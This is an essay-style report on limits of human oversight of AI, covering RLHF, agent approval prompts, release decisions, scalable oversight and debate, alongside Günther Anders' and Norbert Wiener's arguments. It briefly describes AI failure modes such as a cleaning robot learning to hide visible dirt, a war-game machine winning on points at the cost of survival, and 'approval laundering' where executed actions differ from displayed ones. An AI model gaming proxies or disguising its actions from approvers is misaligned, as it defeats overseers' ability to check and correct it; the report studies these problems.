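# The gap between what people can build and what they can imagine, as a limit on human oversight of AI

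## What it means to oversee an AI system

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people supervise an AI system and can correct it, stop it, or refuse to let it run. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems, and AI companies build it into their own procedures. But can someone responsibly approve a system whose effects they cannot picture? The philosopher Günther Anders raised a form of this question in the 1950s, when he argued that people could now make things, above all nuclear weapons, whose effects they could not imagine or feel.

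Much depends on what "responsibly" means. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that effective oversight requires four things: causal power (the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects), epistemic access (the person knows enough about the situation), self-control, and fitting intentions. On this account, the first three are together enough to make the person morally responsible, and someone can be unsure or even ignorant about parts of the situation and still know enough to reduce the risk. The paper's answer to the opening question would therefore probably be a qualified yes, but it would still be difficult to decide how much knowledge is enough.

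Causal power and knowledge also seem to go together in practice. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an oversight experiment in which a drone crashed. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link to the crash. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

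In this report, an overseer is a person, or a group acting as one, whose approval is required for an AI output, action or release. The downstream effects of an approval are all its consequences, including those for people the overseer never meets.

### Approving an output, an action or a release

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what text comes next. This alone does not make it a useful assistant, so developers train it further. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the model's answers, and developers use the comparisons to make the model more likely to give the kind of answer people prefer.

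*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this with GPT-3. The company hired 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good answers for the model to imitate. They then ranked the model's answers to about 33,000 prompts, and the team used the rankings to train a separate reward model to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. Finally, the team trained the language model on about 31,000 prompts without human ratings. The reward model scored its answers, and the training adjusted the language model to score higher.

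A contractor who ranks two answers helps shape a reward model, which then scores answers that no contractor reads, and the finished product reaches users the contractors never meet. The effect was large. The contractors preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes human feedback as still a central method, though developers now also use feedback from other AI models and rewards based on results a program can check, such as the answer to a maths problem.

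Approving an action is a different job. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an AI agent as a system that pursues a goal using tools such as a web browser, a memory and a computer interface. Many agents show the user what they are about to do and wait for permission. Each request is small, but there can be hundreds of them. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), users have to pursue their own goal, grant permissions, assess the agent's accuracy, judge whether its steps are safe and appropriate, and foresee the consequences, all at the same time. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) set limits in advance, followed the agent as it ran, or reviewed the result afterwards. How closely they looked depended on risk, trust and time pressure. Even a careful user may approve the wrong thing, because the action on the screen can differ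 from the one the system executes, a problem that *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) mentions as "approval laundering".

Overseers also approve the release of whole systems, where one decision covers everything the system will later do. The overseer is usually a group. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. Release can also come in stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats research, internal deployment (use inside the company) and external deployment separately. Companies sometimes withhold approval. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on November 30, 2026, Anthropic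 paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) described the announcement as a delay in training.

People who approve a release must rely largely on test results, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that tests before deployment do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. Mistakes can also be permanent, because nobody can recall a model's parameters once a developer has published them for anyone to download.

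### Why scalable oversight became a research problem

All of this assumes that a person can tell good work from bad in the time available. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) illustrates the problem with a robot that cleans offices. The designer wants to know how happy the user would be after spending a few hours inspecting the result closely. Nobody has a few hours for every training example, so the designer relies on signals that are easier to check, such as whether there is visible dirt on the floor. These signals don't fully match what the user cares about, and a robot that learns from them may learn to leave no *visible* dirt. Having a person check each risky action runs into the same limit, since the robot may act too often or too fast for the person to keep up.

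In that first version the constraint is time, while later versions are more about ability. Scalable oversight now usually means methods that would let people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem similarly, as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. The overseers it describes can get help from a capable but untrustworthy AI, but they have no straightforward way to be certain that any decision they make is correct. More time would not necessarily help them. According to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), people can give poor feedback on hard examples even with perfect information and extended time.

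Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, point out that researchers working on oversight pursue two different things. One is a way of training a model so that honesty is its best strategy, and the other is a mechanism that catches a model in use when it says something false or does something bad. The same proposal can serve either purpose. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists debate among the common approaches and adds that these might not scale to superhuman systems.

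Time is again the more pressing shortage, at least inside AI companies. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) note in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Anthropic also reported that, as of August 2026, its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work, meaning that it completes most of a task while a human supervises, corrects its course and approves the outputs. That definition doesn't require the human to understand the outputs. Bodkin and colleagues think the volume of AI output will overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts could not follow, and they call approval without comprehension meaningless.

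*Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) argues for a less strict standard. Reviewers who cannot judge every change to a program can still judge the decisions and contracts that a machine checks the changes against, because those are short, stable and far fewer. Bodkin and colleagues propose audits in which researchers explain their work to an independent auditor without AI assistance and show a deep understanding of its design and behaviour. The researchers need not explain the root causes of a model's behaviour beyond what the industry generally understands. Even this stricter proposal therefore lets people approve something they cannot fully explain, so the disagreement is over which parts an overseer needs to understand.

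### Predicting, weighing and checking

An overseer of an AI system has three tasks: predicting what will happen, weighing it in proportion to its size, and continuing to check. Any of these can fail while the other two go well, so the complaint that an overseer "cannot represent the effects" of a system is ambiguous. It could mean that the overseer cannot predict the effects, that they predict them but give them too little weight, or that they did both when they signed off on the system but have since stopped checking.

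*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about AI agents and users' files. The way users reviewed the agent's actions contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A request to run an installation script called setup.py looks routine, but whoever approves it authorises any code hidden inside the script. A user who cared about the files and checked every such prompt closely could still fail to predict what the command would do.

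In 80 of the reports, the users had let the agent act without asking. Some had switched on a "YOLO mode" that allows everything, because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts per session. These users accepted the risk, so they probably foresaw trouble and cared about it, but they had given up checking. The line between checking and not checking is not always this clear, since fatigue can set in while a person is still clicking "approve", and *Let the Agent Do It?* warns tool designers against reading repeated approval as a preference.

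Failures to weigh harm properly are harder to find in cases like these, because the files belong to the person who approves the action. They are more likely when the harm falls on strangers and the overseer sees it as a number. A reviewer might correctly forecast how many people will be injured, read the figures carefully every month, and still treat 2,000 injuries much as they would have treated 20.

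However good the forecasts are, somebody has to decide how much the predicted consequences matter. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* gives the opinion that even an agent that forecasts better than every engineer may have no right to make the decision itself, which involves trading off costs, risks and obligations that the project's owners have to answer for. That argument is about authority, but it relies on the same separation between predicting consequences and deciding how much they matter.

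Sterz and colleagues divide these abilities differently. Their "epistemic access" combines predicting and weighing, since it covers both knowing which effects an intervention will have and knowing which of those effects are most desirable. They place the ability to keep paying attention under self-control. This seems fine for defining effective oversight, but it is less helpful for diagnosing a failure, because the remedies differ. More realistic tests help with predicting, and fewer and clearer prompts help with checking, but neither does much for a reviewer who sees the right number and is unmoved by it.

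### An invented example: benefit claims

In a hypothetical example, a reviewer at a government office must approve an AI agent that decides benefit claims for 2 million people. The agent wrongly refuses 2,000 of them, or 1 in 1,000.

The reviewer does not know the error rate in advance, so they have to estimate it before they can predict what the agent will do. Suppose the office has old claims with known correct answers. If the agent errs independently on each claim, the chance that a test on *n* claims turns up no wrong refusals is 0.999 to the power *n*. For 500 claims that is about 61%, so the agent would probably look flawless. The reviewer needs about 3,000 claims for a 95% chance of seeing even one error, and about 100,000 to estimate the rate to within a fifth. These figures assume that the new claims resemble the old ones. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025),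 from Google DeepMind, makes the related point about far more powerful systems that a limited amount of expensive oversight will probably prevent harm in the average case but may miss rare failures, particularly when conditions change.

The rate is only part of the prediction. A reviewer also needs to know who the 2,000 are and what happens to them after a wrong refusal. Some will appeal and win, and others may give up, fall behind on the rent or borrow on bad terms. A reviewer who can state only the rate has predicted the agent's behaviour but not its downstream effects.

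Once the reviewer has the number, they have to weigh it. If the refusals do similar harm, 2,000 of them should count about a hundred times as much as 20. The reviewer also has to compare the agent with the current system. If human caseworkers wrongly refuse 3 in 1,000 claimants, that is 6,000 people, and approving the agent would cut the number of wrong refusals by 4,000. A reviewer who rejects the agent because they are haunted by one refused family has also weighed the harms badly. It is unclear whether the reviewer has to imagine any of these people to get this right, or whether multiplication is enough.

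Checking continues for as long as the agent runs. With the claims spread evenly over 250 working days, the agent decides 8,000 a day and wrongly refuses 8. Someone who rereads 100 random decisions a day will find a wrong refusal about once every ten working days, and has to stay alert through the files in between. Rereading only refusals finds these errors much more often. If the agent refuses a tenth of all claims, 1 refusal in 100 is wrong, so rereading 100 refusals a day turns up about one error a day.

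Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, which follows a system over many cases to redesign or retrain it. A caseworker could correct every wrong refusal they review and never notice that most of them went to people with irregular earnings. Someone would have to compare the cases to find that pattern.

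## Anders' argument that people cannot imagine what they make

Günther Anders would probably have told the reviewer in the benefits office that multiplication is not enough, and that nobody can imagine 2,000 wrongly refused people. He put the limit at about ten people. He was writing about the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s, so it takes some work to see which of his reasons apply to AI.

Anders (1902–1992) was a German-Jewish philosopher who studied with Edmund Husserl and Martin Heidegger. He fled to Paris after the Reichstag fire of 1933, moved to the United States three years later and settled in Vienna in 1950, where he became known as a critic of mechanisation and an opponent of nuclear weapons (Dawsey, 2026, *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence*). The first volume of his main work came out in German in 1956 but not in English until 2025, when Christopher John Müller's translation was published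 as *The Obsolescence of the Human*. Its four essays are about the shame people feel in front of their own machines; radio and television; Samuel Beckett's *Waiting for Godot*; and what Anders considered a general blindness to the danger of nuclear annihilation.

### Four forms of the gap

The "Promethean gap" connects these essays. Anders named it after the Titan who gave people fire in Greek myth. Compact's *Günther Anders, the Philosopher at the End of the World* quotes him defining it as the "growing asynchronicity between the human and the world of their own products", meaning that the products develop faster than the people who make them.

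Dawsey reports that Anders distinguished four forms of this gap. One is between making and imagining, since engineers can build a hydrogen bomb but cannot adequately picture what it would do. Another is between doing and feeling, since a bomber crew can kill a hundred thousand people but cannot mourn them. A third is between knowledge and conscience, when people know what their actions will lead to and carry on as if they didn't. The last is between the manufactured device and the human body. Political Theology's *On the Soul and Its Discontents* illustrates this gap with the worker in Charlie Chaplin's *Modern Times*, who cannot keep pace with the assembly line and falls into the machine. Anders ranked this gap above the others, although it has the least to do with nuclear weapons.

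Anders argued that imagination does not simply grow along with power because each human faculty has its own capacity and its own elasticity, meaning how far it can stretch. One faculty can therefore advance quickly while the others stay where they were. In *Reflections on the H Bomb* (1956), he noted that people can produce vibrations that their own ears cannot hear, and argued that they can likewise do things that their moral perception cannot register. He called for a "Critique of Pure Feeling", modelled on Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason*, to find the limits of emotion.

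A year later, in *Commandments in the Atomic Age* (1957), Anders wrote that a person can at best repent the murder of one man and may be able to imagine ten, while destroying a hundred thousand people "causes no difficulties whatsoever". On this account, people can imagine a little more than they can feel, and there is no obvious limit to what they can do. He thought this reversed what earlier generations had taken for granted, that people can imagine more than they can do.

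The four forms don't correspond neatly to the tasks of predicting, weighing and checking. The gap between doing and feeling is mostly about weighing, and the gap between device and body is perhaps closest to checking, since people, unlike machines, tire and lose attention. "Imagining" could mean foreseeing an effect or grasping how much it matters, and Anders rarely separated the two. When writing about the bomb, he seems mainly to have meant the second, because he wrote that people know more than they can imagine or feel. They knew the facts about hydrogen bombs without being moved by them. An overseer of an AI system often lacks the facts as well, a different problem that Anders' account does less to explain.

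### The argument in steps

Anders did not set out his reasoning as a list, but it can be reconstructed as four premises:

1. People's power to make and destroy things keeps growing, while their capacity to imagine and feel reaches a limit.
2. Imagination and feeling are what normally hold people back from doing harm. They lose their grip on a deed that is too large to imagine or feel, so restraint weakens as the deed grows.
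3. This limit belongs to human beings as such, and experts and officials have it too.
4. Division of labour and calculating machines make things worse, because they remove the occasions on which anyone's conscience would object.

It follows that people can do enormous harm, or let it happen, with little inner resistance and without being especially wicked.

The claim about restraint is the most important one here. In support of it, Anders wrote that murdering one person is far harder than dropping a bomb, and that most people would rather shake hands with the bomber than with the murderer. He summed this up in the maxim "The more boundless the deeds, the smaller the hindrance". He also applied it to the Nazi exterminations, which he thought people could carry out precisely because the crime was beyond their moral imagination.

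The comparison between a bomber and a murderer doesn't show that bombing is easier because it kills more people. The bomber is also farther from the victims and acts under orders in a war, and any of these differences might explain it. Anders' maxim that inhibitions and regrets shrink as deeds grow is also stronger than an argument about oversight needs. Oversight would have a problem even if they stayed the same. A reviewer who treats 2,000 injuries like 20 has as much restraint as before, but far too little for the size of the harm. Experiments on how people judge large numbers can help decide whether inhibitions and regrets shrink or stay the same.

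Anders did not want people simply to multiply. He wrote that deaths "cannot really be added" because each one is unique. He considered an individual murder a more human act than a mass killing because the murderer can still react to it in a human way, not because it has fewer victims. If he is right, it is unclear what it would mean to weigh harms correctly. The reviewer in the benefits office can multiply correctly, but Anders would probably have replied that people use arithmetic to avoid thinking about the refusals.

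Anders argued that politicians and military men had ended up in charge of the bomb through the accidents of the division of labour, and that where the end of the world is at stake everybody is "equally incompetent". This is more plausible if it refers to imagining and feeling, since there is no obvious reason to think that training in physics or strategy would help with either. It is plainly false about prediction, because a physicist can calculate the effects of an explosion far better than a passer-by can. Applied to AI, the claim would mean that a company's safety team is no better than the public at feeling what predictions about a model's behaviour mean for other people, even if the team is better at making those predictions.

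Anders also thought that deference to experts did harm of its own. People who believe a problem belongs to someone else's field conclude that they aren't allowed to meddle in it, then that they don't have to, and eventually that they don't need to worry about it.

To apply this argument to oversight, one has to add the premise that an overseer can reliably approve or refuse something only if they can picture and feel its effects at something like their real size. Anders came close to asserting this when he wrote that responsibility is possible only where the power to produce and the power to imagine and feel are in balance. But responsibility differs from reliability. A person might agonise over a decision and get it wrong, or follow a good checklist without any feeling and get it right. Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight, for example, include knowledge and self-control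 but no capacity to picture or mourn anything. The added premise therefore needs its own defence, which Anders did not provide because he was not asking how to run an approval process.

### Coagents and electronic oracles

Anders' claim about divided labour is probably the part of his argument that applies most directly to AI. In *Reflections on the H Bomb*, he asked readers to suppose that the bomb had already gone off and to look for the person who did it. They would find a long chain of partial actions, none of them decisive. Everyone involved would have a good conscience, "because no conscience was required at any point". He connected this with the Latin root of "conscience", *scire*, to know. Specialists who see only their own task do not know what the whole process is for, so blaming them for lacking a conscience would make as little sense as calling a hand cowardly.

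Anders used the term "coagents" for people who are half active and half passive, like cogs in a mechanism, and for people who only trigger an effect that was 99 per cent ready before they arrived. He noted that traditional ethics has no category for either.

The second description fits a user who approves an AI agent's command fairly well. The agent has written the command, chosen the moment and framed the question, and the user only clicks. A contractor who ranks answers for a reward model is closer to the cog. But unlike Anders' coagents, whom nobody asked for a judgment, an overseer is there to give one. Human oversight can even be seen as an answer to his complaint, because it deliberately restores a step in the chain that requires somebody's conscience.

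This works only if the person at that point can see enough and has a real choice. Bauer (2018), in *Schuldlos schuldig im Zeitalter technischer Fernwirkungen* ("guiltlessly guilty in the age of technical effects at a distance"), links Anders to the military idea of a "man in the loop". He observes that with drones and combat robots, people can always claim that someone acted responsibly by pointing to the human who carried out the command. Bauer doubts that it still makes sense to hold individuals responsible in heavily networked systems. That may go too far, but a human presence can make a process look more accountable than it is.

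In the same passage, Anders wrote that people had transferred their bad conscience to computers, or "electronic oracles", which take over the responsibility while everybody else washes their hands of it. *The obsolescence of politics* (Nosthoff and Maschewski, 2019) translates a parallel passage from the 1956 book, in which the human stands beside the computer "partly thankful, partly triumphant". According to Anders, people had already begun handing responsibility to computers in the Korean War, when an "electronic brain" took over strategic decisions from General Douglas MacArthur.

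Anders objected that these machines calculate the best means to a goal from a fixed list of factors, so their operators stop asking whether the goal is right. He also objected that they turn every outcome into a profit or a loss, and so treat any loss as finite and potentially worth accepting. He added that the continued existence of the world could not be one of the factors. Taken literally, this seems wrong, since a programmer could enter the end of the world as a very large loss. He presumably meant that anyone who does so is already treating the end of the world as a finite loss that could be worth accepting.

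The first complaint applies differently to present AI systems, which can discuss whether a goal is worth pursuing, often at length. The calculating machines of 1956 could not. An overseer who also accepts the system's opinion on that question has handed over more than Anders feared. He expected that nobody would dare to mistrust the machine's answer, because that would call the whole mechanised way of life into question. This claim is about social pressure, so it could be true even of overseers with an excellent imagination.

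### The Hiroshima pilot

Anders later found a real person who seemed to fit the theory, a Texas pilot named Claude Eatherly. According to Suri's *80 years after Hiroshima, the legacy of a Texas pilot lives on* (2025), Eatherly was one of about 90 people who took part in the two atomic bombings. On August 6, 1945, he flew ahead to check the weather over Hiroshima. Bryden writes in *The Myth of Major Eatherly* (1962) that at 7.30 Eatherly saw that cloud covered most of the city but that the target, a bridge near a military headquarters, was clear, and he signalled to the bomber behind him to go ahead. The cloud then broke up, and at 8.15 the bomb fell a thousand yards beyond the bridge, over the centre of the city.

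In the 1950s Eatherly attempted suicide, forged a cheque, held up shops without taking anything and spent long periods in a veterans' hospital in Waco, Texas. Anders read about him in a magazine and wrote to him on June 3, 1959. This is the first of their letters in *Burning Conscience* (Eatherly and Anders, 1962). Anders told him that technology now makes it possible to use people "like screws in a machine", in actions whose effects they cannot see or imagine and would not approve of if they could. He wrote that people used in this way become "guiltlessly guilty".

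In the letter, Anders told Eatherly that his attempt to repent had to fail, because nobody can repent 200,000 deaths. Anders wrote that he should keep trying anyway, because only the experience of failing could stand in for repentance and prevent people from taking part in such a deed again. He contrasted Eatherly with Joe Stiborik, a radar operator on the plane that dropped the bomb, who had said that for him it was "just a bigger bomb", and with President Truman, who had publicly denied any pangs of conscience.

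But these examples are hard to reconcile with the claim that everyone shares the same limit. All three men faced the same number of deaths, and only Eatherly broke down. Anders could say that none of them could feel the deaths fully, and that Eatherly at least tried. That reply is reasonable, and it helps the case for his proposed remedy, but it means that the response depends more on whether a person tries, which varies, than on a fixed human capacity.

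Bryden objected that Anders was turning a troubled man into a myth. He also objected that calling the other flyers automata denied them the ability to reason, when they had decided, on the information they had, to obey "what seemed a terrible but necessary order". William Bradford Huie published a sceptical book on the case in 1964. Commentary's *The Eatherly Case*, which discusses the book, suggests that Anders and his ally Bertrand Russell were gullible about testimony that suited their theories.

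Robert Jungk, who wrote the foreword to the letters and sympathised with Eatherly, says that the pilot took part without realising the role he had been given. If that is right, Eatherly's approval of the target was mainly a failure of information, which is a more basic difficulty for oversight. He reported the weather correctly, and the clouds moved. A better imagination would not have given him the information his superiors had withheld, although it might have led him to ask for it. His case still shows that someone who correctly answers a narrow question ("is the target visible?") can also be approving something much larger.

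### Enlarging the moral imagination

In 1956 Anders called the development of "moral imagination" the crucial task, meaning that people should stretch their capacity to picture and feel the effects of their acts until it matches their capacity to act. He had in mind exercises that he compared to religious ones. The *Commandments* give some idea of what these would involve. In them, Anders tells readers to wake up with the thought "Atom", make themselves feel as much fear as the danger warrants, and widen their sense of time until future generations feel like neighbours.

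Anders called it "an open question" whether this exercise would work, since emotional capacity might turn out to be limited in advance. He thought that only repeated attempts could settle the matter, and that a moralist had to demand the attempt even if they believed success was impossible in theory. He also described a common failure, in which people try to feel an adequate fear, notice that they can't, and then relax and return to everyday life, embarrassed or even relieved. An AI company that asked its reviewers to imagine every affected person before signing off might get the same result. Anders did not explain how to tell a successful exercise from a merely upsetting one.

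The *Commandments* also contain a second proposal, which seems more practical. Anders told his readers to have and use only those things whose "inherent maxims" could become their own. This means roughly that they should ask what a device is built to do to people and whether they would be willing to do it themselves. He wrote that a high official in the atomic field who examined his own conscience would find little that was evil, but would get a very different result if he examined his instruments. An overseer who followed this proposal would judge the design of the system, which is in front of them, and would not have to picture each of its victims.

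Later writers have proposed the same remedy. Nosthoff and Maschewski point out that the mathematician Cathy O'Neil called for "moral imagination" to anticipate the effects of algorithms, apparently without thinking of Anders. Grelz (2025), in *Are We Creating a "World Without Us"?*, contrasts Anders with the philosopher Karl Jaspers, who in 1956 based responsibility for the nuclear danger on reason and political principles. Anders intensely disliked this approach. On Grelz's reading, he thought it moved responsibility from persons to institutions and left people passive.

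### Wiener on the lack of time

Four years after the H-bomb essay, Norbert Wiener gave a different reason for doubting human control. Wiener was the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) begins with programs that played draughts. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such a program could beat the person who had written it. Wiener concluded that machines can exceed some of their designers' limitations.

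Wiener allowed that people may be able to understand the behaviour of any machine they build "sooner or later", but he worried that they might understand it too late. Machines work faster than people, so although people can in theory criticise what a machine does, this criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". He gave the examples of a driver who reacts too slowly to avoid hitting a wall, and the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, who might go bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

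On this account, an off switch is not enough, because people may be able to stop a machine and still not know until too late that they should. Wiener compared such an overseer to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand up because no signals come back from the legs.

The owner of the bottle factory can easily imagine unsold bottles, and would have acted if the information had arrived in time. Anders' agent, by contrast, cannot grasp the consequences "before, during, or after his action". Slowing everything down would be a simple way to tell the two problems apart. If an overseer makes much better decisions with an extra month, Wiener was right about the case. If they read all the reports and remain unmoved, it looks more like Anders' problem. The remedies also differ. Wiener's problem calls for faster feedback, slower machines, or more care before starting.

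Wiener stressed that last option. If people cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, he wrote, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they want. He imagined a machine that learned to direct a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for winning did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. This is close to Anders' worry about calculating machines and their fixed lists of factors. But Wiener thought careful people might avoid this mistake, while Anders objected to the calculation itself.

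Wiener and Anders partly agreed. Wiener ended his article by asking people to use the "full strength of our imagination" to examine where their new powers might lead. He wanted people to use imagination to predict consequences because feedback would arrive too late, whereas Anders wanted them to use it mainly to feel what they already knew.

### Schwarz's application to AI

Elke Schwarz, who works on the ethics of digital technology and autonomous systems, has done the most to connect Anders with AI. In *Günther Anders in Silicon Valley* (2019), she argues that people must exercise their moral imagination so that their capacity for moral responsibility does not "atrophy". She told Christopher Hobson in an interview that with contemporary AI the rift between products and moral imagination "has become a steep abyss".

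The word "atrophy" changes the theory slightly. Anders thinks the capacity to imagine and feel stays roughly constant while people's power outgrows it, whereas a capacity that atrophies weakens through lack of use. On Anders' account, someone who supervises a small AI system with modest effects should be able to manage, but if Schwarz is right, even that person may get worse at the job over the years because the system does most of the judging.

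Schwarz's 2026 essay *Technological Totalitarianism*, in Political Theology, develops the second idea. As people use AI for more of their lives, from job applications to therapy and life-and-death decisions, they start to measure themselves by the machine's speed, scale and efficiency. Anders called this condition *mit-maschinell*, which Schwarz translates as "co-machinistic". The human capacity to relate to one's own actions and take responsibility for them becomes obsolete. Schwarz also insists that Anders was no technological determinist and that he always held people responsible, himself included.

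Schwarz's essay interprets Anders and doesn't report observations of people who oversee AI systems, so it can show that his concepts fit their situation but not that they actually lose this capacity. The concepts also fit AI less closely than they fit the bomb, because a nuclear explosion is one act with an enormous effect, while the effects of an AI system usually add up from many small ones. People can easily imagine each of these small effects. A caseworker can picture a single family whose claim the agent has wrongly refused, and can feel sorry for them. The gap appears when somebody approves the system as a whole, and it is widest for the people who approve a release, since they work with totals and may never see a case.

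### Exaggeration, measurement and ownership

Philosophers in the 1950s mostly dismissed Anders as an alarmist who lacked precision. He accepted part of the charge. According to Political Theology's *Günther Anders as Prophet*, he said he had to exaggerate to make the gap visible. The essay defends him by arguing that prophets' intuition makes up for their lack of analysis. This defense isn't very convincing, since enthusiasts for a technology have strong intuitions too.

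A better defence is that the argument holds without the exaggeration. Anders wrote that people have "no scruples at all" about bombing a city out of existence, which cannot be literally true. Jungk writes in his foreword to the Eatherly letters that there was plenty of self-condemnation in America after Hiroshima, and that the public almost unanimously wanted to outlaw nuclear weapons. Replacing "no scruples" with "far fewer scruples than the deed deserves" keeps most of the argument but weakens the conclusion, because people who still have some scruples can be reminded of them and may need only modest help.

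A harder objection is that Anders offered no way to measure the gap. He was speaking figuratively when he wrote of repenting one death and imagining ten, and he gave no unit for comparing a person's imagination with the power of a bomb. Without one, it is difficult to say whether the gap is wider for AI than for aviation or medicine, or whether it has grown since 1956. A defender could reply that Anders called for an investigation of the limits of feeling and did not claim to have done it. Researchers can also test parts of the theory, such as whether people's concern rises with the number of victims, or whether practice in imagining victims changes a decision. But they cannot test whether someone's feelings are adequate to a million deaths, because Anders denied that deaths add up and so left no standard of adequacy.

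Dawsey, who writes for a socialist magazine and admires Anders, raises a political objection. He asks where the conflict between workers and owners fits if the problem is a universal human failing. Anders had said that it would be "outright absurd" to distinguish a middle-class atom bomb problem from a proletarian one. In Dawsey's view, treating mechanisation as the source of the trouble obscures the role of capital, competition and profit. For AI, the worry would be that the claim "humanity cannot imagine what it makes" suits AI companies because it spreads the blame over everyone.

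Anders appears to have been less naive about power than this suggests. Schwarz quotes his 1964 open letter to Klaus Eichmann, son of the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann, in which he wrote of powerful people who have an interest in keeping others ignorant. In the *Commandments*, he attacks officials who claim that only they are competent to worry about the bomb. Critics of capitalism have also used his idea of the Promethean gap, as Fuchs does in *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology* to criticise businesses built on big data. A limit that everybody shares does not make everybody equally responsible, because some people have far more power to act and more to gain by ignoring the consequences.

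Still, Dawsey's objection seems right about at least one kind of case. Suppose an executive pictures the harm a new model might do to strangers, feels it keenly, and approves the release anyway because a competitor is about to launch. The gap between making and imagining doesn't explain that decision, and more exercises in moral imagination probably wouldn't change it.

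## The view that an overseer can judge without imagining consequences

Anders' argument depends on the premise that nobody can reliably approve what they cannot picture and feel. Research on scalable oversight mostly proceeds as if this were false. A novice at the board game Go cannot tell whether a champion program's move is good. But a second copy of the program can answer with a countermove, the first can answer that, and when the game is over the novice can count the score. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) used this example to argue that a limited judge could supervise a much stronger system. The novice doesn't have to imagine how the game will go, or even understand it afterwards.

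The argument starts from the observation that checking an answer is often easier than producing it. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bug in a program, which is easier to confirm than to find. RLHF already relies on this, since a contractor can rank two answers without being able to write either. But RLHF stops working when a flaw is too subtle for the contractor to notice. Developers could then train a second system to point out flaws, but its criticism might also be mistaken and need criticism of its own, and so on. Irving and colleagues describe debate as the natural limit of this series.

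### How a debate works

Two copies of an AI system receive the same question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and then a person decides which copy gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. Another model, like the reward model in RLHF, can learn to predict the person's verdicts and judge most of the debates.

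Suppose a judge has to decide where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge now has to check one fact about passports, and hasn't needed to imagine either trip in full.

A complete justification would be a huge tree containing every argument, every reply to it and every reply to the reply. The debate follows only one path through this tree, but that should be enough because Bob and Alice each chose their turns to attack the other's weakest point. If Alice had made a worse mistake somewhere else, Bob would have attacked her there. A debater who drops one line of argument and starts another loses, so neither can escape by changing the subject.

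Irving and colleagues also imagine a dispute about a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. The debaters narrow it down to a single inference. Both might accept that all objects of a certain kind are unique and that a particular object is of that kind, and disagree only about whether that object is unique. The judge can see that it must be unique without knowing what most of the words mean. Irving and colleagues expect this example to make readers uneasy, and they leave it to experiments to show whether real people can judge this way. Their whole proposal depends on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

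### What a limited judge could decide in principle

The best-known argument for debate comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by how the work of solving them grows with the length of the question. A procedure runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of that length. If the steps grow as the square of the length, for example, doubling the length quadruples them, which is tolerable. A procedure whose steps double with every added symbol is already impractical for a question of 100 symbols.

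NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" has a proof that someone can check in polynomial time. One example is whether 300 exams fit into 20 time slots without any student having two at once. Finding a timetable may take an extremely long time, but checking a finished one is easy. A judge who faces a single AI system is in the same position as someone checking the timetable. The system can do work that the judge could not, but only if it can present the result in a form that the judge can check alone.

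PSPACE contains the questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a version of Go with a limited number of turns. Winning one game doesn't prove that the answer is "yes", because the first player needs a response to every possible reply. PSPACE includes everything in NP and, as far as anyone knows, many harder questions.

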